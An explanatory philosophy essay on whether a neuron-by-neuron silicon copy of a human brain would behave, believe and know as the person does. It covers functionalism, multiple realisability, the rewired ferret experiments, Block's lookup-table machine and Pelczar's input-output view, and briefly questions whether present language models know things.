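# Would a silicon copy of a human brain behave and know as the human does?

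## The question and the terms it uses

The neuron replacement scenario is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces one neuron in a living person's brain with a silicon chip that responds to signals from neighbouring cells by sending the same signals the neuron would have sent. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one until none is left. Philosophers have told versions of this story since at least 1980, mostly to argue about whether the patient's words would still mean anything and whether the patient would still be conscious. It also raises the plainer questions of whether the result would behave as the person did, believe what the person believed, and know what the person knew.

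A silicon copy could behave as the person did without knowing what the person knew. It might have no beliefs at all, or it might share all the person's beliefs but still lack their knowledge, since knowing takes more than believing.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) describes the surgery step by step. The first chip replaces a neuron and needs tiny transducers to convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into digital form, and to convert the chip's output back into electrical and chemical signals. Once the surgeon has replaced a neighbouring neuron too, a digital connection can join the two chips, and the transducers between them can be removed. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry remains only at its edge, and by the end it plays no essential role. If glial cells (the brain cells that are not neurons) turn out to matter,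 the surgeon replaces those as well. The body stays, and at every stage the brain receives input from it and controls its movement.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, imagined a different operation, performed while the patient is awake. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain, writes a program that models that layer, and adjusts the program until its signals match the tissue's almost perfectly. The patient can then press a button that lets the program's output override the tissue's, to check that nothing feels different. If nothing does, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the layer and goes down to the next. Eventually the skull is empty, and the surgeon connects the computer running the whole simulation to a new body.

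Both operations produce a silicon copy, an imagined artificial brain with the same functional organisation as a particular human brain. Most of the dispute is about what "the same functional organisation" covers and how much follows from it.

### Functionalism and functional organisation

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role: what causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares mental states to mousetraps. Anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap, whether it works by a spring, glue or a trapdoor. Dark clouds or a forecast cause the belief that it will rain, and together with a wish to stay dry, that belief leads a person to pick up an umbrella. For a functionalist, whatever plays this role in a system is likewise the belief that it will rain.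 Because the role can be described without mentioning neurons, functionalists usually accept multiple realisability, the thesis that one kind of mental state can exist in physically different systems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces functionalism back to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described reasoning as a kind of reckoning, and to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. The modern doctrine took shape in the 1960s, mainly in Hilary Putnam's work.

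Functional organisation is the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. On Chalmers's definition, specifying it means listing the parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state and the system's output depend on the earlier states and the input. The parts can be made of anything. For example, a pedestrian crossing might have a button, a timer and two sets of lamps. Pressing the button starts the timer, and when the timer runs out, the traffic lamps turn red and the walking lamps turn green. The organisation would be the same whether an engineer built this with relays or a microchip, or a man in a booth did it with a stopwatch and coloured flags.

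The timer and the man would have the same organisation at one level of detail, but someone who counted every relay in the timer as a part would find no match between the relays and the man. A brain also has many organisations, depending on how finely one divides it. Chalmers points out that one could describe a brain as just two components, its hemispheres, but this would leave out nearly everything of interest. He chooses a level fine enough to determine how the whole system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough. He also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states when they are compared, so a person's sleeping twin does not count as a match for the person awake.

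Functionalism and the claim that the mind is a computer program are different views, although writers often treat them as one. Piccinini distinguishes them in *The Mind as Neural Software*. Functionalists identify the mind with the functional organisation of the brain, or of anything functionally equivalent to it. Computationalists hold that this organisation is computational. A person can hold either view without the other, so a functionalist could doubt that Moravec's program would do what a brain does and still expect some other artificial device to do it.

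### Two rival views

Behaviourists tried to explain mental states in terms of behaviour alone. In logical behaviourism, one version of this view, "Amelia is thirsty" means roughly that Amelia will drink if someone offers her water, other things being equal. The philosopher Ned Block explains that behaviourism appealed to people partly because it was scientifically respectable, because outsiders can observe behaviour but not a mental state that is something beyond behaviour.

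But no belief produces behaviour by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. He has the ordinary belief without the behaviour that was supposed to define it. Functionalists handle this case by including other mental states in the definition. On their account, the belief that it will rain leads people to take umbrellas if they want to stay dry, and Gene does not want to.

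The identity theory goes wrong, if it does, in the other direction. Its defenders hold that each type of mental state is a type of neural state. The stock example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. A functionalist can agree that C-fibres do the work of pain in humans. The identity theorist makes the stronger claim that this firing is what pain *is*, and it seems to follow that a creature without such fibres has no pain, however it is organised. (Some philosophers now argue that the identity theory is less restrictive than this.)

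These views have different implications for the silicon copy. For a behaviourist, the copy has the person's beliefs if it has all the person's dispositions to behave, and the same is true of a device that produces that behaviour in a wholly different way. A typical identity theorist will say that the copy lacks the person's beliefs because it lacks the neural states that those beliefs are identical to. Functionalists count the copy as a believer if its internal organisation matches the brain's at the right level of detail, but they need not say the same of every device that merely behaves like the person.

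### Belief and knowledge

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true, without the doubt that "I believe so" often signals in ordinary English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) stresses that most examples are mundane, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can have this belief without thinking about the mug. It shows when she reaches towards the desk because she wants coffee, or infers that the mug is not in the dishwasher.

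A belief is also about something, here a mug and a desk. Philosophers call this property intentionality, and desires have it too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes the two by how each can succeed. A belief is true if the world already is as the person takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants.

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, similarly defines belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. It also reports that many cognitive scientists and philosophers accept some form of functionalism about what makes an attitude a belief rather than, say, a hope. The functionalist premise in the argument below is therefore common in the field, though disputed.

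Knowledge requires at least a true belief that the person did not reach by luck. If a man glances at a working station clock, sees that it is ten past eight, and is right, he knows the time. If the clock had stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, he would form the same belief and still be right, but only because he happened to look at that minute. Most people would not call this knowing. Philosophers have discussed similar cases since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, which *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) cites for the point that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. They still disagree about what else knowledge requires.

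### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for a knowing machine takes five lines:

1. Functional organisation fixes beliefs: two systems with the same organisation, at a fine enough level of detail and in corresponding states, have the same beliefs.
2. Silicon could have a human brain's functional organisation.
3. The silicon copy would therefore behave and believe as the human does.
4. Some of those beliefs are knowledge.
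5. So a machine can know, in the sense in which humans know.

Line 3 makes one claim about behaviour and another about belief. The claim about behaviour follows almost directly once the copy matches the person at a level of detail that settles how a system is disposed to behave. With the same sort of body in the same sort of surroundings, such a copy will act as the person would. The claim about belief is substantive and depends on premise 1. An identity theorist can accept everything said about the copy's behaviour and still reject the claim about belief.

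Premises 1 and 2 are also independent. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the laws of nature might sharply limit which materials can have the organisation that a mind needs, perhaps to neurons, glia and the like. He is writing about consciousness, but the point also applies to belief. If the laws did this, organisation would still fix what a system believes, but nobody could build a silicon copy. The "could" in premise 2 therefore has to mean physically possible, that is, allowed by the laws of nature, because a copy that people can merely imagine would not support a conclusion about what machines can do. Conversely, a silicon copy might be possible even if organisation did not fix belief. Zenon Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, described a patient whose chips all work and who goes on speaking exactly as before, but who "would eventually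 stop meaning anything by it".

Premise 4 is about the copy's beliefs, so the fact that people know things is not enough to establish it. A woman knows that her sister broke an arm in 1998 because she was there when it happened. If engineers built a copy of her brain from a scan last Tuesday, the copy would be in the matching state even though it did not exist in 1998. This difference is harder to notice in the gradual version of the story, where one body goes on living one life while the surgeon works. In either version, premise 4 requires that whatever made the woman's belief knowledge also be true of the copy.

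If the argument works, it shows only that one possible kind of machine could know things, namely a copy of a person who already knew things.

### The step to present AI systems

People often go on to conclude that present AI systems, in particular the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, know things. They reason that machines can know, and that these systems answer questions the way someone who knows the answers would.

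This does not follow. Premise 1 applies to systems that share a human brain's functional organisation, and a language model is not a copy of anyone's brain. Engineers train it on large amounts of text, and it resembles a knower in the answers it gives. Even if everything with the brain's organisation would answer like a knower, it would not follow that everything that answers like a knower has that organisation. The argument also does not show that a system without the human organisation lacks beliefs, because it gives one way for a machine to have them and there might be others.

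The step from answering, or from behaviour more generally, to believing and knowing needs a premise. One candidate is an appeal to consistency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* calls the Other Minds Reply. It holds that people judge whether others understand a language only by how they behave, so they should also accept that a computer understands if it passes the same tests. John Searle, whose argument against machine understanding prompted the reply, answered that his question was what people attribute to one another when they attribute understanding, not how they can tell that others understand.

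Another candidate is a theory of belief on which prediction is enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a formulation by Goldstein and Lederman that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this theory, a good record of prediction would establish that a language model has beliefs, but a handful of right answers would not. Herrmann and Levinstein also require more than a single verbal report. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists their conditions for attributing belief as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

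Even a premise of this kind would establish only belief, and the further step is about knowledge. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to the tracking data. If the package does come on Tuesday, the answer was true and matched what a well-informed clerk would have said, but it was a guess. Yildirim and Paul use a separate term, "instrumental knowledge", for what language models have. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains this as statistical connections that make useful predictions possible, without the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have. Present systems can be said to know a great deal in this sense, but line 5 is about knowing in the human sense.

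## The argument that the same mental state can exist in different materials

Under Premise 1, belief depends on functional organisation and not on material. The usual reason given is multiple realisability, the idea that the same mental state can exist in different materials. Hilary Putnam brought this idea into the philosophy of mind in a 1967 paper, which he later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). His examples were pain and hunger rather than belief, and he offered his conclusion as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn.

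### Putnam's argument

Putnam was arguing against the identity theory, which he took to be about physical-chemical states of the brain. For pain, he reasoned roughly as follows:

- (a) If pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, then every creature in pain has a brain in that state, and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain could have a brain in it.
- (b) Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain.
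- (c) Their brains differ so much that they probably share no such state.
- (d) So pain is probably not a physical-chemical state of the brain.

The condition in (a) is strict because identity theorists took "pain is brain state X" to be a law of nature, and a law would also apply to extraterrestrials that nobody has met. Putnam treated (b) as obvious. He was more careful about (c), because evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice. The eyes of octopuses and mammals are physically almost identical although they evolved from different kinds of cells, and pain might also have the same physical basis in both animals. But the identity theory covers every mental state, so a single state that octopuses and mammals share, such as hunger, would refute it if that state were physically different in their brains. An identity theorist could still define "the octopus state or the mammal state"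 as one physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

He argues for functionalism separately. People call an animal thirsty because it looks for something to drink and stops once it has drunk. So any animal that counts as thirsty has at least roughly the same pattern of causes and effects, whatever its chemistry. Similar behaviour is some reason to suspect similar organisation and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

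The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* retells a later example of Pylyshyn's that does involve belief. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows that 911 is the emergency number can predict the next digit. But people learn the number and find out about emergencies in many ways, and Pylyshyn thought the brain events involved might have little in common. A physiologist who traced the nerve signals in one caller would miss the generalisation that covers all such callers.

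### A machine table and two devices

Putnam used a machine table to define functional organisation precisely. For every combination of a state and an input, the table gives the probability of each output and next state. The example below is a box with a red button, a blue button and a bell, and every probability in its table is 1 or 0.

| | Someone presses red | Someone presses blue |
|---|---|---|
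| State 1 | No ring; go to state 2 | No ring; stay in state 1 |
| State 2 | Ring; go to state 1 | No ring; go to state 1 |

The bell rings on every second red press, unless a blue press restarts the count.

One engineer builds the box with water. Each red press pours a measure into a hinged cup. The cup holds one measure, but a second tips it over, and it hits the bell and empties. A blue press drains the cup. State 1 is the empty cup and state 2 is the half-full cup. Another engineer builds the box with a circuit whose voltage is either low or high. If the voltage is low, a red press raises it. If it is already high, a red press makes a hammer strike the bell and the voltage drops to low. A blue press sets the voltage to low, whatever it was before. State 1 is the low voltage and state 2 is the high one.

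Both boxes fit the table exactly. State 2 is whatever state the box enters when someone presses red in state 1, and in which pressing red again rings the bell. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block explains that such a table mentions inputs and outputs explicitly but defines the states only implicitly, by their place in the table.

Nobody thinks either box believes anything. Putnam remarked that everything fits some machine table under some description, so having a table does not by itself give a thing a mind. He thought a creature that can feel pain needs a particular kind of organisation, with something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body. He also required that none of its parts have this kind of organisation on their own, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. The boxes show that water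 and electronics can share a table with two states, but it is much harder to establish whether neurons and silicon can share one as complicated as a person's.

### Fodor on psychology and physics

Jerry Fodor used multiple realisability to argue that psychology does not reduce to physics. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, means by "special sciences" all the sciences other than basic physics, and he sets out what it would take to reduce one of them. Suppose psychology has a law that one kind of state brings about another, written S₁ → S₂. A reduction needs three further laws:

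- S₁ ↔ P₁
- S₂ ↔ P₂
- P₁ → P₂

The first two are bridge laws, which match each psychological kind with a physical kind. The last is a law of physics, and the psychological law follows from the three together.

Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good because people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. If the law is true, it applies to every monetary exchange, whether people pay with wampum, dollar bills or cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all of them would be an enormous list joined by "or", and Fodor saw no chance that such a list would pick out a natural kind in physics. He expected the same of psychology and neurology. Every event of believing could be a neural event even if no single kind of neural event matched a given kind of belief.

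Fodor denied that if each item on the list leads by law to its own result, then the whole list leads by law to the list of results. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat. But he did not think it was also a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat.

The philosopher David Lewis had already suggested a reply for identity theorists in 1969. Pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as "the winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" can both be true if they are about different weeks. Temperature is similarly one thing in a gas and another in a solid or a plasma, yet its reduction is a textbook success. Jaegwon Kim accepted this kind of local reduction, with a separate bridge law for each type of structure.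 An identity theorist can therefore allow different realisations by giving up the claim that pain is the same physical state everywhere. Such a theorist could also say that belief is one physical state in neurons and another in silicon, and would then have no general reason to deny that the copy believes things.

### Animals, possible creatures and silicon

People who appeal to multiple realisability may be claiming that different animals in fact realise the same mental state in physically different ways, that physically different systems could do so, or that silicon could realise a state that neurons realise in people. These claims need different evidence.

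To support the claim about animals, a researcher must show that two species share a mental state and that their brains produce it in relevantly different ways. Memory is a common candidate. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, human memory depends on the hippocampus, while bee memory depends on very different structures called mushroom bodies. But the philosopher John Bickle argues that such differences disappear at a finer level of detail. His evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecules in their neurons to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. When experimenters altered a single protein in the chain, the animals kept their short-term memories but could not make them last. Ken Aizawa replied that the proteins, and the genetic sequences that code for them, also vary between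 species. It is therefore hard to say whether these animals share one mechanism without first choosing a level of detail.

One confirmed case in animals would also prove that the same mental state can be realised in different ways. Without such a case, we would need to know which properties of neurons matter to a mental state and whether the laws of nature allow anything else to have them. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, two critics of the thesis, insist that claims about what is possible also need evidence, and that the best evidence would be many actual cases.

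The claim about silicon needs further evidence. Octopus brains are very unlike human ones, but they are still made of neurons, so they cannot show what happens without neurons. The relevant evidence concerns what neurons contribute and whether silicon parts could contribute the same. The philosopher Rosa Cao has used neuroscience to question whether they could. The claim about silicon could also be true if the claim about animals were false. Even if every animal that gets hungry inherited the same mechanism from a common ancestor, engineers could still build a different one.

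Fodor offered little evidence about silicon. He wrote that it seemed increasingly likely that automata could have psychological states without neurological ones, and he referred to progress in computer simulation. If those states include beliefs that people also have, his claim is close to the conclusion about the copy in line 3 of the argument, so it cannot also support premise 1.

### Whether the supposed cases are real

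William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) object that philosophers compare minds in less detail than brains. Philosophers count a human and an octopus as both hungry because both look for food, even though the two animals do so differently. Yet they count the two brains as different because of small anatomical details. Bechtel and Mundale argue that mental states and brain states match up if one compares them at the same level of detail. They also point out that neuroscientists have learned much of what is known about vision by comparing brains across species, which would be a strange method if each species realised vision in its own way.

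Aizawa replied in 2009 that multiple realisation does not prevent comparisons between brains, and that brain-mapping studies do not rely on psychological functions in the way Bechtel and Mundale suppose. Carrie Figdor added that neuroscientists use the term "degeneracy" for cases in which different structures perform the same function, partly because brain scans of people doing the same task often show activity in different areas. These replies show that neuroscience is compatible with multiple realisation, but not that an octopus and a human have the same kind of hunger. Bechtel and Mundale still seem right that mental states and brain states should be compared at the same level of detail. Their objection has less force against the silicon copy, which by stipulation matches one particular brain in fine detail.

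According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro objects that a difference in material matters only if it affects how a thing does its job. He compares two corkscrews of the same design, one made of steel and the other of aluminium. These are not two realisations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense, because the metals do not differ in any way that affects pulling a cork. If two devices do differ in the properties that matter, Shapiro thinks they share little beyond something dull, such as the ability to remove corks, and there is no good scientific reason to treat them as one kind.

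In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro propose a test for multiple realization. Two systems must perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways, and the differences must contribute to what the functions have in common, not just to how they vary. They accept that some cases pass, including the camera-like eye and the compound eye. But they argue that cases involving mental states are much rarer than functionalists need, and they defend a modest identity theory.

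The comparison with corkscrews does not obviously count against the silicon copy, because the answer depends on which properties of neurons matter to belief and whether silicon can have them. If silicon parts have all of these properties, then by Shapiro's standard the brain and the copy are the same kind of realisation, like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, and it seems to follow that the copy believes what the person believes. If silicon parts lack any of them, the copy may not share the person's beliefs.

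Carl Gillett and Aizawa defended multiple realisation more directly in work published in 2009, arguing that it occurs at every level of the nervous system, from the proteins in neurons up to cognition. Their detailed example was vision. They think philosophers find this controversial because of a mistaken assumption that a property and its realisers belong to the same thing. In scientific explanations, the realisers usually belong to that thing's parts.

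Aizawa (2013) also described realisation by compensating differences, in which a change in one underlying property makes up for a change in another. In an electrical circuit, for example, ten volts across five ohms gives a current of two amperes, and so does twenty volts across ten ohms. Voltage and resistance both affect the current and both differ between the two cases, yet the current is exactly the same. This answers Shapiro's suggestion that relevantly different realisers will share only a vague similarity. It does not show how often brains realise beliefs in this way, which would require evidence about brains.

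### The rewired ferrets

Both sides can argue over the results of an experiment on ferrets. In a normal ferret, nerves from the eye lead through the visual part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the visual cortex, and nerves from the ear lead through the auditory part to the auditory cortex. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerves from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, and the auditory cortex then developed with signals from the eye. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) describes cells in the auditory cortex of these ferrets that respond to visual stimuli.

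*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared the rewired auditory cortex of four ferrets with the visual cortex of three normal ones. Many cells in normal visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle, and the cells in the rewired cortex were just as sharply tuned. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the same kind of stimuli. Both rewired and normal visual cortex had "pinwheels", points around which cells preferring different angles are arranged in a circle, but the rewired cortex was less orderly, with only 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex.

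Also in 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested what the animals do with these signals. They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain, leaving the other side normal for comparison. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the researchers trained the ferrets to go one way for a light presented to the normal side and the other way for a sound. They then presented a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went the way they had learned for lights; they would have gone the other way if they had taken it for a sound.

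The researchers also checked which pathway the animals were using. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, report that damage to the ordinary visual pathway made no significant difference, while damage to the rewired auditory cortex largely eliminated the response to light but left the response to sound intact. The rewired animals could also tell finer stripes from coarser ones, though less well than normal ferrets.

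Defenders of multiple realisability hold that these ferrets see with tissue that would otherwise have served hearing. Shapiro and Polger reply that the case fails their test because the rewired ferrets see worse than normal ones, so the function is not the same. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics add that the rewired cortex grew some of the anatomy of visual cortex, so it differs less from normal visual cortex than it seems to. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks the test itself may be at fault. Living systems often keep a function going when their parts change, and a test that rules out many such cases may leave out something important about how those systems are organised.

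The poor eyesight is weaker evidence than Shapiro and Polger suggest. According to *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory Cortical Areas*, the rerouted signals are sparse and come from only one class of retinal cells. Some of the deficit may therefore come from poor input to the cortex rather than from the cortex's limited ability to process it. Single cells were also tuned as sharply as normal despite the disorderly map, which may be a case of the same function with a different layout, though a cell's preference for an angle is much less than a mental state.

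Makin and Krakauer doubt that the auditory cortex took on a new kind of processing. Detecting a light needs only a general ability to detect signals, which the auditory and visual cortex may both have had from the start. They quote the original researchers' own suggestion that different sensory areas may perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. If so, the ferret experiment shows how similar two areas of cortex are. Either way, it does not test silicon, because it replaces one piece of living cortex with another.

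### Putnam's case against his own functionalism

Putnam first used multiple realisability to defend the view that mental states are computational states, but in *Representation and Reality* (1988) he used it against that view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that systems in different computational states can share a mental state, just as systems made of different materials can. If so, a mental state is no more identical to a computational state than to a chemical one.

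The states in a machine table have no definition apart from the table, so a box with a third button and extra rows in its table has, strictly speaking, different states. Likewise, two people who both believe whales are mammals differ in many other beliefs and habits, so a complete table for one would not fit the other. A functionalist then has to say which part of the table makes this the same belief in both.

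This difficulty does not arise for the silicon copy, because it shares the whole table with the original. Premise 1 is only that the same organisation is enough for the same beliefs, so someone can accept it and still agree with Putnam that people with different organisations can share a belief.

Multiple realisability removes at most one objection to the copy, that silicon is the wrong material however it is arranged. Putnam did not think functionalism even required matter, since a body together with a soul, if souls exist, could also fit a machine table. But multiple realisability gives no reason to think that any particular machine has a mind. Behaving like a human is not enough to show that it has one unless input-output functionalism is true. As Polger and Shapiro point out, two systems can behave alike in the same circumstances while different psychological functions produce the behaviour.

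## How exact a copy must be to behave the same

Whether two systems are "functionally identical" depends on the level of detail, as the pedestrian crossing showed. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, calls the parts of a system black boxes, because only what they do matters. In his example of a computer's processor, a box could be a single logic gate or the whole arithmetic unit, which contains many gates. An engineer who copies only the processor's overall behavior may build something in which nothing corresponds to the gates. Software that imitates each gate matches the processor at that finer level, even though the imitation gates are only numbers in a memory chip.

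For a copy of a brain, there are at least five levels to choose from.

| Level of detail | What the copy shares with the person | What may differ | Does the same behaviour follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily behaviour | Everything the body would do in any situation | Everything that produces the behaviour | Yes, by definition |
| The brain's inputs and outputs | How signals leaving the brain depend on signals that have entered it | Everything in between | Yes, by definition, if the brain has the same connections to the same kind of body |
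| Computation | The steps that lead from inputs to outputs | The parts that carry out the steps | Only if those steps account for all the brain's outputs, which is an empirical claim |
| Neurons | Each neuron's connections and its responses to signals | The chemistry inside each cell | Only if nothing else in the brain affects behaviour, which is an empirical claim |
| Molecules | The kind and position of every molecule | Which individual molecules they are | Only if the molecules settle behaviour, an empirical claim that few scientists doubt |

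In the first two rows, the description of the copy already includes its behaviour, so the open question is whether anything that behaves that way has a mind. The lower rows describe a mechanism, so the claim that the copy will behave like the person is a prediction that could be false. For example, if a hormone makes certain cells fire more readily, a chip that ignores the hormone will behave differently from the cell it replaced, even if it handles signals from neighbouring cells well.

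The second row's condition about connections also matters. Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, imagines that surgeons disconnect a sane man's brain from his body and reconnect it differently. His brain has not changed, but his body now behaves like an insane person's.

A silicon machine cannot match a brain molecule for molecule, because it is made of a different substance. At most, it could match the brain in computation, by calculating what the brain's molecules would do. "Silicon copy" usually means a machine that matches the brain neuron by neuron.

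### Block's lookup-table machine

A device could match a person's behaviour without having anything like a person's inner workings. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes one that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers recording every conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

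When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types out the fourth. It will respond sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

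Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other, so his brilliant games are no evidence that he is clever. Block does not extend this to every machine that people design. If engineers gave a machine general abilities to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own and not the engineers', just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'.

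The machine could also control a body. Block argues that rounding off the signals from a person's senses would make no difference to behaviour if the rounding were fine enough. With the signals rounded, a person can receive only finitely many streams of input in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, describe a list of this kind for a whole life. It starts with every combination of light, pressure and so on that could reach a man's body at the first moment of his life, and his response to each. It then gives every input that could follow, and his response to that, for 150 years. Philosophers call a creature controlled by such a list a Blockhead.

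Nobody could build a Blockhead, because it would need a stored response for every possible history of inputs. If a person could receive only one of ten possible inputs each second, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible histories after eighty seconds, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reply that even if the laws of nature rule Blockheads out, the example can still test whether the concept of intelligence requires more than behaving exactly like an intelligent person. That seems right, but it also means that Blockhead is no evidence that a machine people could build would match all of a person's behaviour without having a mind.

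*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in how it uses language, not in its inner processes. This is harder to say about a Blockhead, because its list covers everything the man would say or do.

### Whether the inner wiring matters

Pelczar arranges theories of mind on a spectrum, starting with the view that makes it easiest for a machine to have a mind:

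- Behaviourism: the right dispositions to behave are enough.
- Input-output functionalism: a system needs a brain of some kind, natural or artificial, but only the way its outputs depend on its inputs matters.
- Mainstream functionalism: the processing in between matters too, down to the level of neurons, but the material does not.
- Organicism: only a living organism can have a mind like a human one.

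Pelczar's example of a behaviourist is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that he knew a person when he talked to one, and that Google's language model LaMDA was a person. His example of an organicist is Block, who replied that all the systems we are sure are sentient use mainly electrochemical signals to process information, and that it would be foolish to assume this is unimportant. Godfrey-Smith (2026) describes a similar view, biological naturalism, which holds that the biological details of nervous systems might affect whether something has a mind.

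A silicon copy that matches a brain neuron by neuron has a mind on all of these views except organicism. A Blockhead has a mind only according to behaviourism and input-output functionalism. Mainstream functionalists and Pelczar, who defends a form of input-output functionalism, agree about the silicon copy but disagree about machines that match a brain only in its inputs and outputs.

Pelczar's claim is about cognition, which includes believing, wanting and being intelligent, and he argues separately about conscious experience. He holds that a person's beliefs consist in the activity of the neurons at the brain's edge, where signals enter and leave, and in how outgoing signals depend on earlier incoming ones. He counts these as properties of the brain itself, so on his view a paralysed person still has beliefs, even though their body is not disposed to do anything.

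Pelczar gives two arguments that a brain's cognitive properties are its input-output properties. The first is that people ordinarily think of beliefs as the direct causes of the behaviour that shows what someone believes. The brain's input-output properties directly cause this behaviour, and its wiring affects the behaviour only by affecting those properties. So beliefs are input-output properties. The second argument is that brains evolved mainly for cognition, and also mainly to make bodies behave in ways that help to spread the genes that build them. A brain does this through its input-output properties, so Pelczar concludes that these are its cognitive properties.

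Pelczar concedes that a mainstream functionalist can resist both arguments by saying that thinking is partly a matter of *how* the brain does its job. He replies that the functionalist must then explain why some feature of the wiring is necessary for thought, and he rejects the explanations he has come across.

One such explanation is efficiency. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, held that intelligence consists in avoiding searches that grow exponentially, and a Blockhead's search grows exponentially. Pelczar points out that warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals both regulate their body temperature, though warm-blooded ones use more energy to do it. A Blockhead might likewise think, but less efficiently. Another explanation is that reasoning requires some beliefs to depend on others. For example, a woman who infers that the sun is about to rise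 because the rooster is crowing would not have done so without her belief about the rooster. Pelczar answers that input-output states can depend on one another in the same way.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson object more specifically that a Blockhead has no beliefs, because beliefs have to develop out of earlier beliefs and experience. What a person is disposed to do on Tuesday depends on what she thought on Monday and what has happened to her since. In a Blockhead, the entries for Tuesday existed from the start, and Monday's events only select which of them to use. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that sends the cook to another page for the sauce. The duck recipe determines which page the cook turns to, but not what is on it.

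Pelczar replies with a story about a demon who writes down, before a man is born, every set of dispositions his brain could have. The man's brain cannot change by itself. At each moment the demon looks at the brain's earlier states and its present input, finds the matching entry and puts the brain into the state described there. Pelczar thinks the man would obviously still have beliefs. Some early modern philosophers thought that God brings about every change in roughly this way, and even if they were wrong, their theory does not imply that nobody believes anything.

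This is a good answer to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, but it does not refute mainstream functionalism. The man in the story has an ordinary human brain at every moment, with all its neurons and connections. The story suggests that a mind can survive when something outside the brain links one moment to the next. It gives no reason to think that a mind could exist without the neurons and connections, which a Blockhead never had.

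Pelczar also discusses a case in which part of a woman's inner wiring is in one state whenever she believes a certain thing and in another whenever she believes the opposite. A surgeon switches that part to the opposite state and at the same moment rewires its connections, so that the switch affects nothing else. Mainstream functionalists might say that her belief has changed. Pelczar says it has not. He compares the part to a wooden rod with a magnet spinning at its end. The magnet produces a field, which normally accompanies the rod's turning, but if the rod comes loose from the magnet, turning it does nothing. He thinks people have always found that the part's state matches the belief only because the part was always connected to the brain's outputs.

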